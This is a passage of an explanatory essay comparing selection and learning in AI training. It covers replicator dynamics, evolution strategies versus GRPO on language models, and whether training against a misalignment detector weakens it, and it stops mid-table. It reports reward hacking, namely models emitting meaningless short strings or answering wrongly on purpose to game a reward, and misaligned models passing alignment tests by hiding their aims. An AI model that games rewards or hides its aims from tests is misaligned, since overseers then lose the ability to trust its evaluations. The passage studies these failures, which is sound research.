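Suppose instead that A is a single model and that engineers retrained it. If the population is the fleet, A's improvement counts as transmission. But an analyst could treat A's answers as the population, as Skinner in effect did with an animal's responses. Harmful answers fell from 2% to 1.5% of the total, so their relative fitness is 0.75, and harmless answers have a relative fitness slightly above 1. No harmful answer turned into a harmless one, so the transmission term is zero and all of A's improvement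 counts as selection.

The arithmetic is correct, but all the change would count as selection whatever the engineers had done, because a harmful answer stays harmful. Counting answers therefore can't show whether selection happened. To work out what happened to a fleet, the most useful members to count are probably sets of weights that somebody can copy, retrain or withdraw, each with a known parent.

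Even at that level, learning can end up in the selection term. Frank separates learning that a system passes on from learning that it does not, and illustrates the second kind with a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros, and only one particular string brings success. A random string has about a one in a million chance of matching it, and near misses bring no advantage, so selection cannot favour strings that are closer to the target. Hinton and Nowlan then let each individual flip its digits at random for several rounds during its life. Selection can now favour strings that start closer to the target, because they are more likely to reach it and so leave more copies. The copies get the original string, not the improved one.

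If users prefer a chatbot that corrects itself during a conversation and forgets everything afterwards, its share of traffic grows while its weights stay the same. An analyst who compares the chatbots' weights will then attribute the whole change to selection, even though this chatbot became popular because it could learn.

### Bayes's rule and the replicator equation

If nobody retrains anything, selection changes the shares by what biologists call the discrete replicator equation. With xᵢ for the share of variant i:

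new xᵢ = xᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis Hᵢ after someone has seen evidence E:

new P(Hᵢ) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

P(E | Hᵢ), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence E if Hᵢ is true. P(E) is the average likelihood over all the hypotheses, weighted by how probable each was beforehand. Replacing probabilities with shares and likelihoods with fitnesses turns P(E) into mean fitness and Bayes's rule into the replicator equation.

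The fleet can illustrate both learning and selection. Suppose a user doesn't know which assistant she is talking to. Based on the original traffic, she assigns probabilities of 50% to A, 30% to B and 20% to C. She asks one question and gets a harmless answer, which A gives 98% of the time, B 96% and C 90%. Multiplying gives 0.49, 0.288 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum, 0.958, gives her new probabilities of 51.1%, 30.1% and 18.8%. Now suppose the company runs 1,000 copies in the original proportions, asks each one question, and shuts down every copy that gives a harmful answer. On average, 490 copies of A, 288 of B and 180 of C survive, so their shares of the fleet match the user's new probabilities. After ten harmless answers, or ten rounds of shutting down copies, both sets of figures are 60.3%, 29.4% and 10.3%. The user's figures changed because she learned about one assistant,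 while the fleet's changed purely by selection.

Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), independently noticed the match between the replicator equation and Bayes's rule. Both treat Bayes's rule as the special case, since the likelihood of evidence under one hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. A variant's fitness can depend on the rest of the population, as when users leave an assistant because too many others are using it.

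Iacovacci (2026) argues in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the match between evolution and Bayesian learning holds only for selection in infinite populations without mutation. He objects to several biologists' proposal that evolving populations learn about their surroundings as a Bayesian does. He also notes that many systems grow in proportion to something and are then rescaled to add up to one, though they aren't performing inference. The point about mutation matters most for AI. A fleet that changes only by selection never acquires a fourth assistant, just as a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the evidence. Once engineers retrain A between rounds, the equation needs an extra step. Iacovacci cites Akyıldız's *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) for the finding that mutation corresponds to a different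 part of statistical forecasting, in which the forecaster allows for the hidden state having changed since the last observation.

### A learning rule that follows the replicator equation

Bayes's rule describes beliefs, and the chatbots in this example learn from rewards. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, connected that kind of learning with selection too. The rule behind the result, usually called Cross learning, is simple enough to check by hand. A system chooses among actions at random, with probability xᵢ for action i, and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It then moves its probabilities towards the action it took:

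new xᵢ = xᵢ + τ r (1 − xᵢ)

new xⱼ = xⱼ − τ r xⱼ, for every other action j

where τ sets the size of the step. The probability of action i rises when the system takes i and falls when it takes anything else. Averaging over what it might do, with rᵢ for the reward of action i and r̄ for the average reward at the current probabilities, gives

average change in xᵢ = τ xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

This is the continuous-time replicator equation, with rewards as fitnesses. An action becomes more common if it earns more than the system's average reward. For example, a chatbot might refuse half of all harmful requests, earn 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, and have a τ of 0.1. Its probability of refusing then rises to 0.55 if it refuses a request and stays at 0.5 if it complies. The average of the two is 0.525, which is 0.025 higher than before. The formula gives the same increase, 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.025.

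A single chatbot doesn't follow the average, because luck decides which actions it tries. If τ were 1 and both actions earned a reward of 1, the chatbot would repeat its first choice for ever. Börgers and Sarin showed that the effect of luck disappears in the limit as the steps become smaller and more numerous. In the precise version given by Norman (2023) in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, the step size τ shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows so that steps × τ approaches a fixed time t. The learner's probabilities then converge in probability to the replicator equation's values at t, which means that the chance of an error larger than any given size approaches zero. The result holds for any finite t, so it doesn't by itself establish where the learner ends up. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin add that when certain conditions fail, an effect called probability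 matching operates alongside the replicator process.

The connection lets researchers use what biologists know about evolving populations to predict how learning systems behave. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, a 2015 survey by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, reports that it began with one-shot games and that others later extended it to more complex ones. Norman used the connection to study two price-setting algorithms. In his simulations, they learned to collude until he imposed a tax scheme he had adapted from evolutionary game theory.

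Real learning rules take steps of a definite size, and the match between learning and selection can then break down badly. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares a biological model of selection, a model of imitation and a standard learning algorithm, all of which reduce to the replicator equation as the step size approaches zero. In discrete steps they may behave drastically differently, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions.

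Other learning rules don't follow the replicator equation even with tiny steps. The two-action chatbot in the first section adjusted a weight rather than a probability. With small steps, its probability p of refusing grows on average in proportion to p²(1 − p)², whereas under Cross learning it grows in proportion to p(1 − p). These expressions differ by a factor of four at p = 0.5 and by a factor of about 100 at p = 0.01. A rare but well-rewarded behaviour would therefore become common much more slowly in this chatbot than in a population under selection, and someone who assumed the equations were the same would get the timing badly wrong.

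### Frank's single equation

Frank's claim is much broader. He argues that natural selection, Bayesian updating, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms are special cases of

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

where θ is whatever changes, such as a network's weights or a population's average trait. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to θ, or how much better things get for a small change in it. The metric M converts that slope into a step, and can make the step longer in some directions than others. The bias b covers changes that the current slope doesn't drive, such as momentum, where an algorithm carries over part of its previous steps. The noise ξ averages to zero.

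Frank derives this from the Price equation. The covariance of fitness and a trait always equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait, so the selection term becomes M f, where M is the variance and f is the slope. In the invented fleet, the variance of the harmful-answer rates is 9.16, and an assistant's relative fitness falls by about 0.12 for each extra point in its rate. Multiplying the two gives −1.1 again. The transmission term becomes b, and Frank adds the noise at the end.

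He then lets the population shrink towards a single point. The variance goes to zero and the statistical slope becomes an ordinary gradient, so M has to come from something other than the variance. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate. In the first section's toy network, f (the slope of the cost with its sign reversed) is 4 and M is 0.1, so the weight moves by 0.4. Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, also fits. It keeps a running average of recent slopes, which goes into b, and another of their squares, which it uses to set M separately for each weight.

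Frank says that the equation is "not an empirical hypothesis", and that when he derives it, it is only a way of dividing change into parts. No experiment could contradict it. It is useful for comparing algorithms by where they get M, f and b. He arranges them along a spectrum, from methods that use only the slope and curvature at a single point to methods that measure both across a population of alternatives.

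Which term of the equation a change falls under still depends on the level being described. If engineers retrain assistant A by gradient descent, the step is part of M f when we describe A's weights, but part of b when we describe the fleet.

### Is gradient descent selection?

The readers of *Optimisation* who disagreed about this did not have such an equation, and it helps both sides. Those who see gradient descent as selection can now point to more than a resemblance, because selection itself can be a form of gradient ascent. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* notes that the replicator equation follows a gradient, in a suitable geometry, whenever the fitnesses come from a single underlying function. One of the readers argued that both processes work locally, with little or no foresight, in a space of very many possible designs. Frank adds that when training uses small random batches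 of data, noise sometimes dominates the slope, and the network's wandering path then covers the surrounding weights roughly as a population would.

But Frank's derivation also shows where selection and learning differ. In the fleet, M depends on which assistants exist. If A, B and C had all given harmful answers 4% of the time, the variance would have been zero, and moving users between them could not have changed the average. The toy network had no variation either, but its weight still changed. Frank makes a similar point about biology, where strong selection uses up the variation it depends on, so progress in that direction slows until mutation restores the variation. Gradient descent does not depend on variation, so it does not slow for this reason.

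The reply that gradient descent chooses among all the small steps available doesn't seem to answer this, because nobody builds or tests those steps and the calculation produces one of them directly. Frank's own result also explains why the shared mathematics can't settle the matter. Once M, f and b are known, further information about the frequencies of different variants doesn't help predict how far θ moves, so we can't tell from the size and direction of a change whether a population produced it.

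One reader in the same discussion suggested that gradient descent might be selective in a more literal sense. A network's random starting weights might already contain many small circuits, and training might mainly strengthen the useful ones. That would be selection from an existing pool, though inside a single network. Another reader replied that as far as they knew this was false, and the exchange ended there. Researchers could test the suggestion, unlike most of the claims in this dispute.

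Under the definitions used here, gradient descent is learning. The distinction between selection and learning matters in practice because they leave different systems behind. Selection left 5% of users with assistant C, which still gives harmful answers 9% of the time. If the company moves traffic back to C because it's cheap, the average rate of harmful answers will rise again without any training. Training replaced the version of A that gave harmful answers 2% of the time, and that version is gone unless somebody saved the checkpoint.

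### What a real decomposition would need

To do this for its own chatbots, a company would first need usage shares at both dates for each set of weights, not just for each product name. Grouping versions under one name can hide all the selection that took place, as the example of A's two versions showed. Outsiders can test an assistant's answers but often won't know how many people use each version.

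The company would also need version histories, because the transmission term compares each descendant with its parent. If engineers replaced C with an unrelated model and kept the name, the fall from 10% to 9% would look like improvement within a lineage, even though one lineage had ended and another had begun. The basic Price equation doesn't cover a model with no ancestor in the old fleet, so the analyst would have to add a term for new arrivals.

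Finally, the testers would have to measure the same version more than once. Suppose they put 1,000 requests to A at each date. They should expect about 20 harmful answers before and 15 after, but chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about six, so they could learn very little from a fall of five. They would need around 5,500 requests at each date for the expected fall to be twice the typical chance variation.

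Repeated tests also guard against mistaking the end of a run of bad luck for improvement. If the company always retrains whichever assistant scored worst, part of that assistant's later improvement may be luck of this kind. Iacovacci treats each mutation as a natural experiment with the unmutated parent as the control, but this relies on mutations arising at random with respect to their effects, and engineers don't choose models for retraining at random. Retesting the old checkpoint alongside the new one, on the same requests, would remove most of this error. In the invented example, assistant B is a partial check, provided that nobody retrained it. Its rate was 4% at both dates. If it had been 3.5% at the second date, the most likely explanation would be that users were asking for different things, and A's half-point improvement might have the same cause.

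## One language model trained by gradients and by evolution strategies

A company's fleet mixes selection with retraining. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by training one copy of a language model with gradients and another with evolution strategies. Several teams have done this since 2025. They disagree about which copy does better at the task and how much the copy trained by evolution strategies forgets. But where they have compared the weights, the two methods changed them in very different ways.

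### One step of evolution strategies

An engineer starts with a model whose weights are θ and makes N copies of it. To every weight in every copy she adds a random number, drawn afresh from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. She gives all the copies the same questions and scores each copy. She then standardises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that an average copy gets 0 and a better one gets a positive number. Finally she changes the original model:

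new θ = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy i before scaling by σ, Zᵢ is that copy's standardised score, and α sets the size of the step.

The toy network in the first section had a single weight, w = 1, and a loss of (w − 3)². Let the score be minus the loss, σ be 0.1 and α be 0.05, and suppose the random draws for two copies are +1 and −1. Their weights are then 1.1 and 0.9, and their scores are −3.61 and −4.41, which standardise to +1 and −1. The new weight is 1 + 0.05 × ½ × (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) = 1.05.

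Nobody has tested a network with a weight of 1.05. Pure removal would have deleted the copy at 0.9 and kept the one at 1.1. Evolution strategies discard both, and the worse copy affects the result as much as the better one because its negative score pushes the weight away from 0.9. The method is therefore a hybrid. The variants exist before the feedback arrives, as Cziko's test for selection requires, and the only feedback is one score per variant, but the engineer then averages the variants into a single model and makes the next N copies from that.

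The step also estimates a gradient. In the example, the scores differ by 0.8 and the weights by 0.2, and dividing one by the other gives 4, the slope that the gradient calculation found. The general version is in the work of Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. If F(θ) is the score, the average score of a cloud of copies around θ is a blurred version of F, and its slope is

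(1/σ) × average of F(θ + σε) ε

The blurring helps when the reward jumps from 0 to 1, as it does when a program marks an answer right or wrong. Such a reward is flat almost everywhere, so its slope at a single point is not useful, but its average over many nearby parameter settings changes smoothly.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO, the gradient-based method in these comparisons, starts with a single model. It samples K answers to the same question and standardises their rewards, as the section on bacteria and language models described. The training program then calculates how the probability of each answer depends on every weight in the network. Leaving out some safeguards, the update is

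new θ = θ + γ × (1/K) × Σ Aᵢ × (slope of log π(yᵢ))

where Aᵢ is the standardised reward of answer yᵢ, π(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives that answer, and γ is the learning rate. Answers that scored above average become more likely and the others less likely.

One safeguard limits how much a single batch of answers can change the model. If the limit is 20%, an answer with a positive score stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. A second safeguard penalises the model for drifting away from the starting model, though some teams switch this off.

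The two updates have the same form, a sum of directions weighted by standardised scores. GRPO calculates its directions from the network, while evolution strategies draw them at random. GRPO also compares different answers from one model, whereas evolution strategies compare different models.

### From walking robots to language models

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s. Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used them to train small networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. With 1,440 processes running in parallel, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. Some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which never happened with the gradient-based method the team used for comparison. On Atari, an hour of training with evolution strategies used about as much computation as a day with A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Evolution strategies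 did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

The Atari work also showed that copies with different weights may not behave differently in any useful way. In some games, the randomly changed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores gave little guidance. The team had to alter the network's design before random weight changes produced enough variety in behaviour.

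Salimans and colleagues explained that randomness in the weights is preferable to randomness in the actions when a task takes many actions. Methods like GRPO choose each action at random, so the noise in their estimated slope grows with the number of actions. Evolution strategies draw one set of random numbers per copy of the model, so their noise does not grow in this way. This matters for language models because an answer may consist of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), each of which counts as an action, with a single reward at the end.

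Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty of exploring a model's weights in random directions depends on how many directions affect the score. For example, feeding every input to a simple linear model twice doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. A model with billions of weights may therefore be easier to explore this way than one would expect from its size.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights. They used 30 copies of the model, whereas earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so any difference in score came from the weights. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to use arithmetic to make a target number from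 given numbers, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

Across seven models, evolution strategies raised Countdown accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO. Evolution strategies took the smallest model, with half a billion weights, from 0.1% to 14.4%, while GRPO got it no higher than 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO found too few good answers to learn from, whereas random changes to the weights can produce a better model to continue from. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since it learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail.

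Qiu and colleagues also claimed that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. They rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for giving answers as short as the shortest correct one, such as "Red" when asked for a primary colour. Models trained by GRPO with little or no penalty for drift sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, while those trained by evolution strategies, which had no such penalty, never did.

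They measured drift by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities P and Q that two models give to the same outputs:

KL = Σ P log(P/Q)

Drift is 0 if two models agree exactly, and about 0.5 if one says yes half the time and the other 90% of the time. At similar rewards for brevity (0.919 and 0.911), the model trained by evolution strategies had drifted 0.81 from the original, and the one trained by GRPO had drifted 1.59.

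Qiu and colleagues think hacking was absent because evolution strategies reward a group of models with slightly different weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights scores badly on average. This is plausible, but it would not prevent a trick that works across the whole group. The evidence is also thin, with four runs in each of two settings. If evolution strategies hacked this reward in one run out of five, eight runs would still show no hacking about 17% of the time.

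### An ability that kept declining

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. GRPO scored slightly higher on most of the sets. The researchers describe evolution strategies as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but on Countdown the smaller model scored only 15.2% with evolution strategies, against 37.6% with GRPO.

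They then tested the 1.5-billion-weight model on HellaSwag as it trained on Countdown. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy had almost levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 steps, the model trained by evolution strategies had moved about a thousand times as far from its original weights as the model trained by GRPO.

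Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large changes, which also affected most of the weights. Under GRPO, about 95% of the weights changed by less than a millionth. The link between large changes and forgetting is a correlation from one training task and one test of an older ability. However, the older ability kept declining when there was almost nothing left to gain on the new task, Countdown, so learning that task does not fully explain the decline.

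### Four tasks in a row

Hoy, Wang and Pan made the most detailed comparison in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026). They used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Each task had 200 training examples. They first trained a separate copy of the model on each task, with these results in per cent.

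| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

By the paper's estimate, evolution strategies used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps and 11 times as much for 300. The table therefore shows that the method can reach the same accuracy, but not that it does so efficiently.

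Next they trained one model on all four tasks in turn. With 300 steps per task, evolution strategies clearly damaged performance on the earlier tasks, so they used 100. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score rose 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell 1.3 under GRPO. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so changes of this size could easily be chance. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a fall of 3.7 points is well beyond what chance would likely produce.

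Hoy and colleagues describe the model trained with evolution strategies for 100 steps per task as comparatively stable, but its Countdown accuracy, averaged over their three runs, fell from 74.5% just after Countdown training to 64.9% after training on the other three tasks. Under GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with a 3-billion-weight Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under evolution strategies and rose slightly under GRPO.

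The team also measured how far training on one task shifted the model's outputs on the other three. In all twelve combinations, the median KL divergence over three runs was higher for evolution strategies than for GRPO. For example, training on mathematics shifted the chemistry outputs by 0.31 under evolution strategies and by 0.01 under GRPO. But the runs varied greatly. In one GRPO run, training on chemistry shifted the BoolQ outputs by 4.4, more than evolution strategies shifted the outputs on any task it had not trained on in any run.

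### Why the weights move so far

Suppose the toy network had a second weight, v, with no effect on the cost. If v happened to go up in the better copy and down in the worse one, the update would raise v by 0.05 along with w. At the next step, v might go down again. In a language model, billions of weights change by chance in this way at every step, and Hoy and colleagues derive how far these changes should move the weights.

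For one irrelevant weight, a step adds (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ. Each εᵢ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it is independent of Zᵢ because the weight does not affect the score. For given scores, the variance of the change is therefore (α²/N²) × Σ Zᵢ². Standardising the scores makes Σ Zᵢ² equal to N, so the variance is α²/N. The steps are independent, which means that their variances add up to α²T/N after T steps. Adding this over d weights gives the expected squared size of the whole change:

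α²dT/N

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This is a random walk, in which the squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 with a model that has 4,022,468,096 weights. With these values, the formula gives a squared size of about 7,542 after 100 steps, or a size of about 86.8.

| Steps so far | Predicted size | Measured, evolution strategies | Measured, GRPO at the same stage | Ratio of the measured sizes |
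|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 | 87 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 | 107 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 | 91 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 | 94 |

The prediction has no adjustable constants and treats every weight as irrelevant to the task. Its close fit means that almost all of the movement was unrelated to the task. If the score changes in proportion to the change in the weights, at most 32 parts in 4 billion of a step's expected squared movement lie along the gradient. The method still works because the useful part tends to point the same way at each step and accumulates, while the random part largely cancels.

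The random walk also explains why Abdi and colleagues saw forgetting continue. Standardising magnifies even small differences between copies to the usual scale, so the steps do not shrink when the task is nearly learned. Under GRPO, a question that the model always gets right produces no update. In separate Countdown runs, Hoy and colleagues found that the distance under GRPO levelled off after about 50 steps, probably partly because their learning rate fell during training.

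### Nearly at right angles, with no barrier between them

Hoy and colleagues compared the directions of the two changes by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was between 0.0001 and 0.0003 at every stage. Two random directions among 4 billion weights would typically give about 0.00002, so the overlap was very small, but larger than expected by chance.

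They then mixed the two trained models, for example by taking a quarter of each weight from one and three quarters from the other. A barrier between the solutions would have made the mixtures less accurate. They tested three mixtures at each stage and found no significant drop in accuracy, and some mixtures did better than either model. Their explanation is that the score changes in relatively few directions and is flat in the rest. GRPO moves mainly in the directions that affect the score, while evolution strategies make similar progress in those directions but also drift in the flat ones, so the line between the two models runs mostly along flat directions.

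The flat region has limits. When the researchers moved a model's weights further in the direction of the evolution-strategies change, its performance on MMLU and IFEval declined much as it did when they moved the weights in a random direction. A weight that is irrelevant to Countdown may still matter for general knowledge, so changing it enough could lower performance there.

It is less clear that both methods made the same useful change. If the evolution-strategies model had made GRPO's whole change plus random noise, the cosine between the two models' changes after the first task would have been about 1/87, or 0.011, roughly a hundred times the measured value. On the published figures, the evolution-strategies model moved less than 1% as far in GRPO's direction as GRPO did. Either there are several ways to get good at Countdown, or most of GRPO's small change was unnecessary too. Hoy and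 colleagues' theory treats GRPO as noiseless gradient descent, and that assumption may be where the theory goes wrong.

### Where the studies disagree

The disagreement about accuracy comes largely from differences in how well GRPO did. Two of the models appear in both early studies. The figures are Countdown accuracy in per cent, and the GRPO figures from the 2025 study are for the better of its two GRPO settings.

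| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.3 | 53.0 | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, the teams' results for evolution strategies nearly match, but their GRPO results differ by 23 points. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in GRPO software, settings and evaluation as possible reasons. The large advantage reported in 2025 therefore probably reflects that GRPO set-up more than the methods themselves. The later work does support another claim from 2025, that evolution strategies are more consistent from run to run. Across Hoy and colleagues' three runs, the standard deviation of accuracy just after training on each task was 1.0 points or less under evolution strategies and 1.3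 to 7.3 points under GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues measured drift on the task they were training the model to do. Hoy and colleagues at first also found less drift with evolution strategies on the trained task, with a KL divergence on Countdown of 0.21, compared with 0.38 for GRPO. The damage appears on other tasks, which the 2025 study did not test.

The number of steps also matters. By the random-walk formula, a typical weight moves by α√(T/N), which is 0.0014 for Hoy and colleagues' 100 steps, 0.0020 for Abdi and colleagues' 500 smaller steps and 0.0024 for Hoy and colleagues' 300 steps. Forgetting was worst in the longer runs, as expected if it depends on how far the weights move. The 3-billion-weight Llama forgot more of its Countdown training than the 4-billion-weight Qwen, so model size may also play a part, but the two models differ in other ways.

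The formula also helps explain why Abdi and colleagues found a thousandfold difference in distance between the two methods, while Hoy and colleagues later found a roughly ninetyfold one. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and Abdi and colleagues' settings, it predicts that evolution strategies would move the weights a distance of about 79, close to the 87 in the later study. The larger ratio must then come from GRPO, which would have moved the weights only about 0.08 in the earlier study, compared with 1 in the later one. Part of the reason may be that Abdi and colleagues gave GRPO a small penalty for drifting and Hoy and colleagues did not.

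### Scoring several behaviours together

Evolution strategies fix a copy's weights before anyone tests it, so an engineer can question the copy in several separate conversations and give it one score for all of them. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) chose the method for this reason in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked each copy a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. A copy got 2 points if it answered correctly and said it knew, 0 if it answered wrongly and said it knew, and 1 if it said it didn't know, whether or not its answer was correct.

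The reward includes points for correct answers because, if it depended only on whether the two replies matched, a model could score well by deliberately answering everything wrong and always saying that it didn't know. Three of these researchers had also worked on the 2025 study, and they evidently did not rely on evolution strategies alone to prevent reward hacking.

Self-knowledge was measured by comparing how often a model says "yes, I know" when its answer is right with how often it says so when its answer is wrong. The measure converts both rates to positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first, so a model that says yes equally often either way scores 0. Training raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights from 0.29 to 1.02. The published results imply that before training the model said yes for about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those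 it got wrong, and that after training it did so for about 70% and 31%.

Park and colleagues say that standard gradient methods can't optimise a score that depends on two separate conversations. That claim seems too strong for reinforcement learning. GRPO needs only a reward and the probability of what the model wrote, so in principle a trainer could treat the two replies as one output and reward them together. Park and colleagues also compare reinforcement learning to conditioning an animal, and evolution strategies to natural selection. The second comparison fits the scoring, since each copy of the model is judged on everything it does, but no copy survives to reproduce.

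To find out which weight changes mattered, the researchers applied only the largest 10% of the changes from the 1.5-billion-weight version to the original model. This produced about three quarters of the improvement, which they think may be evidence of a specialised part of the network for self-knowledge. But if the changes follow a bell curve, as a random walk implies, the largest tenth accounts for about 44% of the total squared change. Some of the concentration would therefore appear even if no part of the network were specialised.

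### What the weights reveal about training

Someone with copies of a model from before and after training could probably tell which of these two methods trained it. In Hoy and colleagues' main runs, about 88% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under evolution strategies. GRPO also changed each block of weights in fewer directions, with an effective number of 60 to 103, compared with nearly 1,100 for evolution strategies.

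Anyone who knew α and N could estimate how many steps the training took. Solving the formula for T with the measured size of 87.28 gives 101 steps, and the true number was 100. In 500-step runs, the squared distance grew almost perfectly linearly, at 96% of the predicted rate for the Qwen model and 102% for the Llama model. The main exceptions were small sets of weights that rescale signals inside the network. Many of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, probably because the score depends on them.

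The cause identified here is adding random noise to every weight and then averaging, which is only one way to select. With 10,000 copies instead of 30, the predicted distance after 100 steps falls from 87 to less than 5. If the engineers kept only the best of the 30 copies at each step, the irrelevant weights would retain all of that copy's random changes, and the distance would be about 950. Evolution strategies that adjust only a small add-on to the network would leave the other weights unchanged. An engineer could also produce a similar spread of changes without selection by adding random noise during gradient-based training.

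Selection among finished models leaves no trace in their weights. If a company trains twenty copies with GRPO, tests them and releases one, the released model has the small, concentrated changes that GRPO made. An investigator would need the company's records to learn that the other nineteen existed.

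## A flawed test used to train models and used to discard them

A company with twenty finished models can test them all and release one that passes, or it can build the test into training and adjust a single model until it passes. Either method would produce a good model if the test were perfect, but if the test is flawed, a pass can be much weaker evidence that the model is good when the model was trained to pass than when the test was only used to discard models that failed.

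### One aligned model in ten

MacDermott (2025) argues for this with a simple example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. An AI model is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. In the example, developers have a list of ideas for training aligned models, but only one idea in ten works. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

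Suppose they save the test for the end. They train a model using an idea picked at random, and if it fails the test, they discard it and start again with another idea. Of every 100 models, about 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Nine of the 90 misaligned models also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes's rule gives the same answer in odds. The odds of alignment before the test are 1 to 9, and an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so multiplying the two gives even odds.

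Now suppose the developers add to the training loss a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, there is a misaligned model with almost the same weights that passes. Gradient-based training can then turn a failing model into a passing one through a small change to its weights, without changing its aims. If training always does this, all 100 models pass and 10 of them are aligned. The chance that a passing model is aligned is then 10%, the same as the base rate, so passing the test is no evidence of alignment.

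The 50% figure follows mathematically from the stated rates and the random draws, whereas the 10% figure is a judgement about what training would do. MacDermott acknowledges that nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path of training, and that 10% is only the likelier answer.

He gives the example of two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who can say that sentence in French, and a passer-by who speaks no French looks up the translation. Alice selects among people as they are, whereas Bob gives them a reason to learn the answer.

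The example uses generous numbers. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or a chance of about 2%. MacDermott concedes that discarding would achieve little in that case. He adds that several decent tests could together be as good as one very good test if they are independent. Seven tests that each double the odds would multiply them by 128 and raise the chance from 1% to 56%. But a model that passes one test by hiding its aims would probably pass the others in the same way, which would make the seven tests little better than one.

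### When training on the test does better

A reply on the same online forum accepts the arithmetic but denies that developers should always keep a test out of training. It writes Bayes's rule with the training method in every term:

odds(aligned | pass, training) = [P(pass | aligned, training) / P(pass | misaligned, training)] × odds(aligned | training)

The fraction measures how well the test separates aligned from misaligned models, and the last term is the base rate expressed as odds. Training on the test will usually shrink the fraction, but it may also raise the base rate. The developers are better off if the base odds rise by a larger factor than the fraction falls. The first two rows below are MacDermott's example, and the third uses invented numbers.

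| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned | Average runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to discard | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| In training, base rate unchanged | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
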